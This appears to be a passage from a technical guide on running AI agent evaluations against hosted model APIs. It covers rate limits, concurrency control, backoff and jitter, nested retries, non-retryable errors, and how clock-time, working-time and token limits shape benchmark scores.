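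The last row applies only where the provider exempts cached tokens, as Anthropic does. Even then, another limit may be reached first. The same tier allows 400,000 output tokens per minute, so if each call produces 1,000, the ceiling is 400 calls per minute, or 100 in progress at once.

An agent's input grows during a run, so the timing of the runs matters too. In the earlier example, the input of a 50-call run grows from 5,000 to 103,000 tokens, averaging 54,000, with no caching. If all the runs start together, the quota allows 100 calls in progress at first but fewer than five at the end. If the starts are spread out, early and late calls mix and the limit stays near nine, so a fixed concurrency works much better.

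The calculation also gives a minimum duration. Each of these runs sends 2.7 million input tokens, so 500 runs take at least 11 hours and 15 minutes at 2 million tokens per minute, whatever the concurrency setting. Inspect users can check the estimates while an evaluation is running with a command that, according to UK AISI, reports each model's input, output and cache tokens per minute.

An agent spends part of its time using tools, so more runs than model calls can be in progress at once. If tools take as long as the model, about 24 runs keep 12 calls in progress. By default, Inspect ties the number of runs to the connection limit, which would leave half the quota unused in this example. UK AISI's *Parallelism* recommends allowing more runs than connections for tasks with tools. However, more unfinished work is then at risk if the evaluation stops.

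The harness also takes time to reach full concurrency. Anthropic's ramp limit caps usage per minute at the account's recent peak plus a fixed step, so usage can rise by at most one step each minute. Under OpenAI's rule of thumb, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per minute takes about 90 minutes.

### Exponential backoff and jitter

Even a well-chosen concurrency produces some failures, and a retry schedule sets how long the harness waits before each new attempt. With exponential backoff, the wait before retry k is:

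wait k = min(cap, base × 2^(k−1))

With a base of 1 second and a cap of 20 seconds, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 20 seconds before each later retry. Nobody can tell in advance how long a fault will last. Short early waits let the harness recover quickly from a brief one, and doubling the wait keeps the number of attempts low during a long one.

The formula works poorly when many calls fail together. Suppose a provider admits one request per second and has just refused 50 calls. The client retries all 50 after exactly 1 second. The provider admits one and refuses 49, which the client retries together 2 seconds later, and so on. Without a cap on the delay, the retries arrive at seconds 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, so the provider admits only six calls in about a minute, although it could have admitted all 50 if they had been spread out.

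Jitter, a random change to each wait, breaks up these waves. In full jitter, the harness picks a random time between zero and the wait that the formula gives:

wait k = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^(k−1)))

The average wait is half as long, but the calls are spread over many seconds. *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) recommends such randomness for distributed systems in general. *Exponential backoff*, a guide from the hosting company Vercel, compares four variants and reports that backoff without jitter causes the most work for clients and takes longest to finish. It also describes a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, when services restarted without randomised backoff and overloaded a shared database. Recovery took about 2 hours and 40 minutes in one region and about 40 minutes elsewhere.

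Retries can keep a service congested even after normal demand has fallen below capacity. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models this as a loop in which congestion slows responses, clients time out and retry, and the retries sustain the congestion. Jitter alone doesn't stop the loop. *RetryGuard* (2025) compares retry methods under sustained overload and finds that backoff and jitter only spread retries over time, whereas a retry budget reduces their number.

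AWS's *Retry behavior* describes such a budget in the client libraries for Amazon's cloud service, where users must currently turn it on. Each client starts with 500 units and uses 14 for a retry after a server or network error and 5 for a retry after throttling. Successful requests refill the budget. When it is empty, the library stops retrying. By default, the library also makes only three attempts per request, with waits after throttling that total about 1.5 seconds on average. These limits suit a website, where a user is waiting, but they are far too low for an agent on its fortieth call, when giving up can lose the whole run.

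A single evaluation is unlikely to overload a large provider, but it can easily use up its own account's rate limit, especially at OpenAI, where refused requests still count toward the per-minute limit.

Many 429 responses include a Retry-After header, which gives the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI advises customers to treat this as a minimum and add a small random delay. Full jitter alone is unsuitable here because it often picks a shorter wait. If the specified wait is longer than the harness allows, OpenAI advises stopping and deferring the request instead of retrying early. It also warns that its client libraries handle long waits differently across versions, so the library version can affect the retry schedule.

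### Inspect's schedule and nested retries

Inspect retries recoverable errors indefinitely by default. According to UK AISI, the first wait is 3 seconds and each later wait doubles, up to 30 minutes. The times below exclude any jitter and the duration of the attempts.

| Retry | Wait before it | Total waiting by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 s | 3 s |
| 2 | 6 s | 9 s |
| 4 | 24 s | 45 s |
| 7 | 3 min 12 s | 6 min 21 s |
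| 8 | 6 min 24 s | 12 min 45 s |
| 9 | 12 min 48 s | 25 min 33 s |
| 10 | 25 min 36 s | 51 min 9 s |
| 11 | 30 min | 1 h 21 min |

Each wait before the cap is slightly longer than all the earlier waits combined. If an outage ends 26 minutes after the first failure, the call has just failed its ninth retry and will wait another 25 minutes even though the provider is working again. A five-minute cache entry will also have expired by the seventh retry.

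A cap of 60 seconds would shorten that idle time to a minute at most, but the harness would make about 54 retries in the same 51 minutes instead of 10. For an evaluation with a few dozen runs, the shorter wait seems worth the extra requests. With thousands of runs, those requests could become a problem themselves.

Inspect users can limit the number of retries or the total time spent retrying. Long waits also count toward the run's own time limit, unless that limit measures working time, which excludes them.

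The provider's client library may retry requests as well as the harness. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Python libraries both retry twice by default, so each attempt by the harness can become three requests. If the evaluator allows the harness 10 retries, it makes up to 11 attempts, and the provider can receive up to 33 requests for one call. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, has two layers of retries. According to its documentation, the outer layer retries three times by default and the inner one four times, which allows up to 4 × 5 = 20 requests.

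*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound for this effect. If each request fails with probability p and each of d layers allows n retries, the average number of requests per call is at most:

((1 − p^(n+1)) / (1 − p))^d

With two layers and two retries in each, the bound is 1.2 requests per call when 10% of requests fail, 7.3 when 90% fail, and nine when all fail. Nested retries are therefore very hard to notice in a test when few requests fail, and they add the most traffic when the provider is least able to handle it.

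The simplest remedy is to turn off retries in the client library and leave them to the harness, which can log them. OpenAI recommends either doing this or counting the client library's retries toward the overall limits. An agent product such as Claude Code, or a gateway between the harness and the provider, may also add its own retries, so the evaluator should check the whole path from harness to provider.

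### Why the formula needs to be published

The phrase "exponential backoff" in a paper doesn't tell a reader how the harness waited. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawEnvKit*, present a system that generates test environments for agents, and describe its retries as exponential backoff with jitter. The formula they print is:

wait = random(2, 4) × (attempt + 1) seconds

This grows linearly. If attempts count from zero, the five waits average 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds, for a total of 45. Doubling from 3 seconds would give 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48, for a total of 93. Inspect's schedule also begins at 3 seconds, but by a tenth retry its wait would be 25 minutes, compared with 30 seconds under linear growth. Linear growth isn't necessarily worse for short tasks, but anyone who reimplemented the harness from the description alone would build a different schedule.

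The time limits also conflict. Each attempt at a model call times out after 120 seconds, and a call can be retried up to five times, but the whole task has only 300 seconds. Six attempts that all time out would take 720 seconds, plus 30 to 60 seconds of waiting. A call that hangs from the start of the task therefore gets two full attempts and about 50 seconds of a third before the task ends. The remaining retries can help only when attempts fail quickly.

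Another appendix gives the maximum as three retries instead of five. That wouldn't resolve the conflict, since four timeouts take 480 seconds.

When a containerised agent product runs out of time, Li and colleagues' system kills the container and records a score of zero. When its own simple agent loop runs out of time, the system grades the work completed so far. In a benchmark designed to compare agents, the same slow provider could therefore reduce one agent's score to zero but lower another's only partly. Li and colleagues don't report how many tasks this affected. It may have been few, because the system runs one container at a time by default, which keeps throttling low.

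A usable description of a retry policy includes the backoff formula with its base and cap, the kind of jitter, the errors that trigger a retry, and the number of retries in every layer. It also needs the timeout for each attempt and the time limit for the whole call. These details take two or three lines in an appendix.

### How Inspect adjusts concurrency

The right concurrency changes during an evaluation as histories grow and colleagues come and go. Inspect therefore adjusts it automatically unless the evaluator sets a fixed number. The method resembles the one that internet connections use to avoid congestion, with slow growth and quick cuts:

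1. Start with 20 calls in progress for each model.
2. Double the limit after each successful round of calls until the first 429 error or the maximum, 100 by default.
3. After a 429 error, multiply the limit by 0.8. Then ignore further 429 errors for 15 seconds, so that one burst causes only one cut.
4. After that, raise the limit by about 5% for each round without problems.
5. Never cut below the minimum, 10 by default.

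Server errors, timeouts and network failures only pause the growth of the concurrency limit. UK AISI reasons that a 429 error means the account is sending too much, while the other errors usually have nothing to do with the evaluator's concurrency, and sending less doesn't end a provider's outage. A call that succeeds after a retry has no effect on the limit.

Suppose each call takes 15 seconds, a round lasts as long as a call, and the provider refuses calls whenever more than 60 are in progress.

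| Time | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Start | 20 |
| 15 s | All calls succeed | 40 |
| 30 s | All calls succeed | 80 |
| 31 s | First burst of 429 errors | 64 |
| 40 s | More 429 errors, within the 15 seconds | 64 |
| 46 s | Another 429 error | 51 |
| 61 s | Successful round | 54 |
| 76 s | One call gets a 503 error and growth pauses | 54 |
| 91 s | Successful round | 56 |
| 106 s | Successful round | 59 |
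| 121 s | Successful round | 62 |
| 122 s | A 429 error | 50 |

From then on the limit moves between about 50 and 62, close to the true capacity, with occasional refusals. UK AISI considers those refusals useful, because if the limit stays at the maximum with no refusals, the evaluator could probably raise the maximum. Inspect logs each change to the limit. A real account with a full token bucket could allow the overshoot for a minute or more, so the limit might reach 100 before the first refusal.

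The defaults don't suit every account. In the opening example the capacity was 12.5 calls, so Inspect would start above it. With histories of 100,000 tokens the capacity falls to five, below the minimum of 10, so throttling would continue even at the minimum. The evaluator can lower the minimum, but UK AISI warns that with few connections and many runs, each run waits so long between calls that its cache entries expire. Starting fewer runs avoids both the throttling and the expired cache entries.

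Treating 429 and 5xx errors differently works only if providers use the codes consistently. On some endpoints, OpenAI used to return a 503 error both for overload and for traffic that grew too quickly, but it now returns a 429 error for traffic that grows too quickly. Under Inspect's published rules, an unchanged harness would once have stopped raising its concurrency limit after such a surge, but would now lower it. The AWS libraries avoid this problem by checking the provider's more specific error code before the HTTP status.

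Other harnesses use different numbers. NVIDIA's *Owning the Model Stack* describes a controller that cuts concurrency by 25% after a 429 error and adds one call after 25 consecutive successes. Promptfoo halves concurrency and also adds one call at a time. It also lowers concurrency preemptively when the provider's headers show less than 10% of the quota remaining.

None of these controllers has data on the requests a colleague's harness is sending. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (2025) points out that independent clients sharing a quota have to estimate each other's behaviour when deciding to retry. One solution is to send all of a team's calls through a single program that schedules them.

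Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, built a scheduler after starting 11 Claude Code agents on a single key. Three of the agents died from connection resets and a 502 error, after using about 45,000 tokens each. To test the scheduler, they ran simulated agents against a simulated API. In the scenario with 11 agents, the API failed 13% of requests at random. Eight agents died without the scheduler, and nine died with only its concurrency limit switched on. Retries were the most important component.

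If 13% of requests fail at random, a run of 10 calls without retries finishes only 25% of the time, whatever the concurrency. Two retries per call raise that to 98%. The simulated agents stopped at the first error that reached them, so the test exaggerates the benefit for a harness that already retries, but it does show that a concurrency limit can't replace retries.

### Static limits, batches and paid capacity

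An evaluator can also avoid throttling by choosing a fixed concurrency or a different kind of service.

| Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Static limit | Easy to describe and repeat | Wastes quota or causes throttling when conditions change |
| Batch interface | About half the price, with separate and higher limits | Up to 24 hours for each batch |
| Priority service | Faster and steadier responses | Higher price per token |
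| Dedicated capacity | More predictable throughput | A separate agreement with the provider, for eligible models |

A static limit is reasonable when the evaluator knows the account's capacity and nobody else uses the quota. Setting it somewhat below the calculated figure leaves room for longer calls. UK AISI advises against static limits in most cases because the best value varies with the time of day.

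With a batch interface, the harness submits many requests together and collects the responses later. According to UK AISI's *Batch Mode*, a batch typically finishes within an hour but can take up to 24. An agent can't send its next call until it has the previous response, so a run of 50 calls would take about two days at one hour per batch and 50 days at 24. Google's batch service doesn't support web search or the model's thinking mode, which could change what the evaluation measures. Batches work well for question-and-answer tests and for grading finished transcripts with a model, which also leaves more of the ordinary quota for the agents.

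Priority service puts a customer's requests ahead of ordinary traffic. Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, compared OpenAI's default and priority services over three days in September 2025. With priority service, GPT-4o's average response time fell from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds, and the standard deviation fell from 26% to 16% of the average. These figures cover one old model over three days, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

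Faster responses don't increase a token quota. In the opening example, the same improvement would cut the calls in progress from 12.5 to about 6.8, but the rate would stay at 50 per minute. Individual runs would finish sooner, but an evaluation that already used its whole quota would take as long as before, unless the paid service had separate token limits, as Anthropic's Priority Tier does. UK AISI's *Model Providers* shows that Inspect users can select an OpenAI service tier with a single argument. A user could easily switch tiers between two evaluations and forget to report it.

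OpenAI offers dedicated capacity through Scale Tier on some models and Reserved Tier for GPT-5.6 and later. Customers on either tier can still get errors if they increase their traffic too quickly, so the harness needs the same retry code.

### Errors that retries can't fix

Some errors continue until a person intervenes. Most errors caused by a spent budget return the same 429 status as throttling, so the harness has to check the error code to tell them apart, as OpenAI advises.

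| Error | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | Malformed request or, at Anthropic, a spending limit that the customer set | Correct the request or raise the limit |
| 401 or 403 | Invalid key, missing permission or unsupported country | Correct the account or its access |
| 404 | Wrong or retired model name | Choose an available model |
| 429, credit_balance_exhausted (OpenAI) | No prepaid credit left | Add credit |
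| 429, organization_spend_limit_exceeded or project_spend_limit_exceeded (OpenAI) | The customer's own spending limit | Raise the limit |
| 429, organization_usage_limit_exceeded (OpenAI) | The monthly limit that OpenAI set | Request a higher one |
| 429, enforced_spend_limit_reached (Anthropic) | The tier's monthly spending cap | Move to a higher tier or wait for the next month |

Anthropic's spending-cap error never has a Retry-After header, so a harness that falls back to exponential backoff could keep retrying until the first of the next month.

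*Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration* (2026) reports a randomised trial of shortened prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which 358 calls succeeded and 841 still failed after retries, mostly because the account had run out of credit. The harness retried each failed call up to three times, after waits of 5, 15 and 60 seconds. If every failed call used all its retries, the waits added up to almost 19 hours. The failures were spread evenly over the six groups, with 138 to 142 in each, but the paper still limits its conclusions to the calls that succeeded.

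An evaluation can reach a spending cap quickly. Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens, so an evaluation sending 2 million uncached tokens per minute would spend $6 per minute on input alone and reach the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's lowest standard tier in 83 minutes. When a call fails because of a spending cap, the harness should pause every run and alert someone, because all the other calls on the account are about to fail too.

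### Retrying a tool action

Resending a failed model call is usually safe because nothing in the agent's environment has changed. It can be unsafe if the harness has already used part of the lost response, or if the provider itself runs tools during the call, because those tools may already have run.

A tool action can have side effects. If an agent posts a review comment on code and the request times out, the service may never have processed the request, may still be working on it, or may have posted the comment without showing it yet. A plain retry creates a duplicate in the last two cases. Checking for the comment first doesn't rule out a duplicate, because the original may appear later. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests how models decide what to do in this situation.

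They consider a retry justified if the agent has reliable evidence that the first attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later, or if the service accepts an idempotency key. This key is an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. In the second case, the retry must use the original key.

Models don't always follow this rule. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when it saw no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna reused the correct one in 39 of 40 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test used four artificial software tasks, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work, but it does show that handling retries is part of an agent's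 ability.

For that reason, a harness shouldn't apply its model-call retries to tools. Automatic retries could duplicate an action and have the duplicate counted against the agent, or hide a failure the agent was supposed to handle. ClawEnvKit, for example, deliberately injects errors or delays into 25% of requests to its simulated services and scores how well the agent recovers. If the HTTP library retried those requests, the agent would never see many of the errors. The safer default is to report the timeout to the agent and let it decide whether to retry, except for tools that only read data or that accept an idempotency key.

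## Choosing time limits when response times vary

Retries can recover a failed call, but they take time, and most harnesses end a run after a fixed period. This limit stops stuck agents and keeps the length of an evaluation predictable. With a hosted model, it also makes runs fail when responses are slow. The evaluator therefore has to decide how long the limit should be and whether time spent waiting counts toward it.

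### How much response times vary

Bian and colleagues sent the same request to models from five companies every hour from 23 to 27 July 2025. The request asked for a story of up to 512 tokens at temperature zero, so the models had about the same amount of work each time. Llama-3.1-405B, hosted by Together AI, took between 6.50 and 449.89 seconds, a 69-fold difference.

For calls from a machine in Wisconsin, the coefficient of variation of response times (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 37% for GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 43% from South Carolina and 106% from Utah. Bian and colleagues suggest queues for scarce GPUs as one possible cause. On 24 July the 405B model answered faster than the 70B model, so model size is a poor guide to how long a call will take.

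These models are old now, and hourly calls can't show whether a slow spell lasts for one minute or fifty. More recently, *Held While Waiting* (2026) reports a median of 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock on 3 September 2026. A median is useful for planning but doesn't show how long the slowest calls take, and those are the calls that cause timeouts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured hosted open-weight models through the last quarter of 2025 and found that latency for the same model differed by provider and over time. They haven't published the threshold they use to count responses as slow, and they acknowledge that percentiles, such as the 95th and 99th, would be more useful to others.

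Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, ran the same GPT-4.1 agent setup 16 times on each of five days, including a weekend, to test whether the day affects whole runs. The agents searched simulated particle-collision data for a hidden signal. At the weekend they spent less time waiting for the API and finished sooner, presumably because fewer customers were using it. Slow periods can therefore last long enough to affect most of a day's runs.

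The average results hardly changed from day to day. Of the 16 runs each day, five failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which Diefenbacher and colleagues consider normal fluctuation. That is reassuring but weak evidence, because so few runs can reveal only large effects. Even if the usual success rate were known to be 80%, a test at the 5% level would miss a fall to 60% about half the time.

### How a delay becomes a failure

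Suppose a run needs 40 model calls and 200 seconds of tool use, and the time limit is 900 seconds. The agent does the same work in each row below.

| Seconds per call | Time in calls | Time in tools | Retry waits | Working time | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 14 | 560 | 200 | 180 | 760 | 940 |
| 18 | 720 | 200 | 180 | 920 | 1,100 |

Clock time is all the time that passes during the run. Working time excludes time spent waiting on retries, connections and other shared resources. At 14 seconds per call, the run fails if the limit applies to clock time but finishes with 140 seconds left if it applies to working time. At 18 seconds per call, it fails either way, because the provider's slow but successful responses count as working time.

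The slowest average call that the run can afford is:

(limit − tool time − waits that count) / number of calls

That is (900 − 200 − 180) / 40 = 13 seconds if the 180 seconds of waits count, and 17.5 seconds if they don't.

Ordinary variation between calls mostly averages out over a run. If calls take 10 seconds on average and vary independently with a standard deviation of 37%, the figure for GPT-4o, the total for 40 calls has a standard deviation of only 23 seconds. The run still finishes about 300 seconds early. A slowdown that lasts for the whole run is a bigger risk. If every call takes 17.4 seconds, two standard deviations above the mean, the run finishes with only four seconds left, before counting any retry waits. One extreme call can also push the run past its time limit. If 39 calls take 10 seconds and one takes 450, the run needs 1,040 seconds.

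A timeout on each attempt protects against that last case. If the harness cancels an attempt after 60 seconds and the next one succeeds, the run loses about a minute instead of seven. But if the timeout is shorter than a long reasoning response needs, the harness will cancel a good response on every attempt.

A recorded timeout doesn't show whether the agent or the API was slow. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents judge whether attackers can exploit a known software vulnerability, with a limit of 10 minutes per run. Of all runs, 98.2% finish in time, and most of the timeouts come from two models. The researchers inspected these timeouts and found that Kimi K2.6 mainly ran out of time on long analyses of large repositories, while MiniMax-M2.7 was mainly delayed by slow API responses. Switching hosts might therefore eliminate MiniMax's timeouts, but Kimi's are at least partly due to how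 the agent works.

Sometimes a run ends at a different limit from the one the evaluator expects. In one setting of *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, the configuration allowed the agent 43,200 seconds. But all 15 heavy runs in that setting ended between 14,400 and 14,405 seconds, because a separate limit on requests to the sandbox (the isolated environment for the agent's tools) took effect first. If several runs last almost the same time, a hidden limit is probably ending them.

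Grading can also have a timeout. In ClawEnvKit, the test-generation system described earlier, Li and colleagues give the grading model 30 seconds to respond and assign a neutral value of 0.5 if it doesn't. A slow grader would therefore lower good grades and raise bad ones, even if every agent finished on time.

### Clock time and working time in Inspect

Inspect, UK AISI's harness, can limit either kind of time. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines the two settings as follows:

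- The time limit caps a run's clock time, including all waits.
- The working limit caps clock time minus the time the run spends waiting.

Inspect counts a run as waiting while it is queued for a model connection or another limited resource, during a model request that fails and is retried, and during the backoff before the retry. Inspect also counts time spent waiting for a batch to be submitted or for a person or model to approve a tool call. Overlapping waits count once. If the run has several parallel tasks and one is using the model or a tool, Inspect generally treats the whole run as working, even if the others are waiting.

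When a run reaches either limit, Inspect stops it without an error and scores whatever the agent has done, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'", according to UK AISI. A slow provider can therefore lower the score without adding to the error count.

The working limit is the better choice when throttling is common. It also excludes time that runs spend in the harness's own queue, which a clock limit would count against the agent. This matters when the harness allows more runs than connections, which is otherwise a good way to use the full quota. However, the working limit has several documented gaps.

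First, working time can include retries. Inspect can usually separate the successful request from retries inside the provider's client library, but it can't for some providers, including Azure AI, Amazon SageMaker and Grok. Those retries then count toward the agent's working time, so two models with the same limit and the same throttling could lose different amounts of time. Turning off the library's retries, where possible, avoids this.

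Second, work can continue during a wait without being counted. Suppose an agent starts a 20-minute training job in the background, and the provider then throttles its next call for 20 minutes. The job finishes but uses almost no working time, so the throttling helps the agent. The same applies to commands that an agent product runs by itself inside a sandbox while Inspect registers a wait.

Inspect checks the working limit only at certain points, such as when the agent makes a model call, so a command that hangs can run well past the limit before the next check. UK AISI's examples give each shell command a three-minute timeout so that one command can't use up all the time for the run.

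For these reasons, UK AISI advises evaluators to always set a time limit as well. Its example combines a limit of 10 minutes of working time with a limit of 30 minutes of clock time. The 30-minute limit is fairly short for Inspect's default retries, because the waits alone total more than half an hour by the tenth retry. An evaluator who wants runs to continue after an outage needs a time limit of hours or a lower cap on the waits.

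Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea outside Inspect in *SciExam for ENSO*. Their agents have six hours of "eligible time", which excludes waits caused by the model provider, to build a model of the El Niño climate pattern. The harness saves each agent's work every five minutes of eligible time, so a graph of scores over time compares agents at the same amount of usable time. Excluding these waits matters even if no run times out, because an agent can keep improving its answer until the end, and under a wall-clock limit an hour of throttling would leave it with only five hours to work.

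### Limits on tokens, turns and cost

An evaluator can also limit the agent's usage instead of its running time. Inspect supports limits on tokens, turns (successful model calls, not counting retries) and cost.

| Limit | Effect of a slow provider | Agents it stops first |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Slow responses and waits both count | Slow agents, whatever the reason |
| Working time | Slow responses count but most waits don't | Agents with slow models or tools |
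| All tokens | None directly | Agents with many calls and long histories |
| Output tokens | None directly | Agents that reason or write at length |
| Turns | None directly | Agents that do little in each call |
| Cost | Expired cache entries make calls more expensive | Agents with expensive models |

The choice between a turn, time or token limit can favour one model over another. When Diefenbacher and colleagues compared four OpenAI models on their physics task, GPT-5 made the fewest calls but used the most tokens and took roughly twice as long as the others. A turn limit would have favoured GPT-5, while a tight time or token limit would have stopped it before the other models.

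A limit on all tokens can be much stricter than it looks because each call sends the history again. The agent in the earlier example starts with 5,000 input tokens and adds 2,000 at each step, so its total input after n calls is 1,000n² + 4,000n tokens. A limit of 500,000 tokens would end the run at the 21st call, when the history is only 45,000 tokens long. Inspect can instead count output tokens alone, or a weighted sum such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. Counting output tokens seems fairer for comparing agents, since the amount of repeated input depends more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. Even then, different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

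Even a cost limit can depend on the provider's speed. In UK AISI's example price list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens for input read from the cache and $2.50 for input written to it. Reading 100,000 tokens of history from the cache costs one cent. If throttling delays the call until the cache entry has expired, the harness has to write the history again, for 25 cents. Under a $2 limit, a handful of such delays would use up most of the agent's budget. A price change or a fallback to another model would also change how much work the agent can do within the limit.

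None of these limits can stop a tool command that never finishes, because the agent's usage doesn't increase while the command hangs. An evaluation that relies on a token limit still needs a clock limit, but the clock limit can be long enough that normal runs never reach it.

### Benchmarks that simulate the clock

Some tasks include deadlines, such as an auction that closes or a message that needs an answer by noon. For these tasks, the harness can run a simulated clock and set how far each model call advances it.

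*ARE* (2025) introduces a platform for such tasks and a benchmark, Gaia2, in which emails and other events arrive while the agent works. By default, the simulation pauses during each model call and then jumps forward by the time the response took to generate, excluding time lost to repeated server errors. In a second mode, every action takes one simulated second, however long the model needed.

On the time-sensitive tasks, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 0% with the default clock and 34.4% with the one-second clock. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from about 8% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could evidently solve about a third of the tasks but was too slow under the default clock. The researchers also tried running in real time, but proprietary models scored lower, largely because of rate limiting. They left those results out because they couldn't reproduce them.

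Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, compared three clocks on 50 games and web tasks. The wall clock lets the environment continue while the model responds, and the paused clock stops it. The token clock moves it forward according to the number of tokens generated:

delay in simulated seconds = tokens generated / 64

A response of 640 tokens therefore counts as 10 seconds, regardless of the provider or time of day. The table shows success rates at high reasoning effort.

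| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token | 30% | 34% |
| Wall | 14% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5 loses 40 points when its tokens are timed at a standard rate of 64 per second, and another 16 when the service's actual speed replaces that rate. The first loss comes mostly from how much the model writes before it acts, so better servers wouldn't reduce it while the rate is fixed. The second depends on the service, but it is less certain because, at two points per task, it is a net difference of only eight tasks. Both losses also depend on the standard rate, since a faster one would leave more time to act.

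*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. Its agents spend a simulated workday in an office, and each model turn takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is responding. Agents therefore miss deadlines because they judge badly or do tasks in the wrong order, not because they respond slowly. This makes the benchmark easy to repeat on a busy API, but it also means that an agent that thinks for ten minutes before every email uses the same 30 simulated seconds as one that answers immediately.

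A simulated clock works only if the harness controls every event in the environment. The harness can delay a fictional colleague's reply, but it can't make a real compiler or training job finish sooner, so most coding benchmarks still need limits in real time.

### What happens when the limit is longer

Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work mentioned earlier, shows how much a real-time limit can affect scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. They found that more than half of the failed runs on the new version had timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, although the models also differed between harnesses. Of all the runs that timed out, 11.8% still passed on the work completed by then.

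Buchanan and colleagues then extended the limits for some agents to up to 32 times the original, which would turn a 900-second limit into eight hours. Agents could stop as soon as they finished, so most didn't need the full time. At the original limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. With the longest limits, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

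The better explanation for GPT-5.4's higher original scores with Codex is that Codex made it faster, not more capable. The speedup is useful, but those scores could reasonably have been read as a gain in capability. At the longest limit, few runs timed out except those using the small Qwen models, so most of the remaining failures were tasks the agents couldn't solve in that setup. The results don't show how much of the lost time was the provider's fault, because all timeouts are in one category. The researchers had also filtered out many runs that ended in infrastructure errors.

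When a limit was too tight, they generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This guarantees that the task is feasible, but an agent using a hosted model may not have time to wait for 40 responses, because the reference solution is a finished script that makes no model calls.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a better way to set a limit, although its experiment varied processor and memory allocations rather than time. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations, with the same Claude model and harness. The strictest configuration stopped a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no cap.

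| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they helped agents solve more tasks, for example by letting them install large software packages. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends choosing a range in which extra resources reduce errors but leave the score about the same.

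Anthropic adds that it has seen pass rates change with the time of day, "likely because API latency varies with traffic patterns and incidents". It calls this anecdotal and gives no figures. The mechanism is plausible, given how many Terminal-Bench runs end at the time limit, but the evidence is too weak to justify adjusting a score. The five-day test by Diefenbacher and colleagues found slower responses on weekdays but no clear change in results, and it compared days rather than hours. Anthropic's advice to spread an evaluation over several times and days is still sensible, because it makes the slow periods less likely to all fall on one model's runs, though it doesn't remove their effect.

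The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, processor capacity and memory, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Agents now have eight hours for every task, and the maintainers report that frontier models rarely or never reach this limit. But Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes timed out. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers also treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so evaluators have to rerun the tasks instead of comparing old scores with new ones.

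With such a long limit, a stuck agent can occupy a machine and use tokens for eight hours, so it helps to add a token or cost limit. A smaller margin over the typical run time can also be enough. In *MorpheusAI* (2026), where agents build simulations of living tissue, runs with GPT-6.1 Sol typically took about 70 minutes under a four-hour clock limit, and only 4 of 225 reached it. None of the 375 runs with the faster GPT-6 Luna did.

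### Whether delay should count against the agent

One view is that delay is noise, because the number of other customers using the provider that afternoon has nothing to do with whether a model can fix a bug. Delay also makes the result impossible to repeat, as Gaia2 reports for its real-time runs. Anthropic points out that a model's developer can dedicate hardware to its evaluations, which outside evaluators can't easily do. A tight clock limit could therefore give the developer's own figures an advantage unrelated to the model.

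The argument for counting delays is that users experience them as part of the service. An agent that finds the right bid after an auction has closed can't win the auction. If an evaluator excludes all waits, a provider that constantly throttles requests can look as good as one that responds at once, which would mislead a company choosing between them. Much of the delay also comes from the model itself. Bian and colleagues found that QwQ-32B produced each token faster than Qwen2.5-72B but took longer to answer maths questions because it wrote far more tokens.

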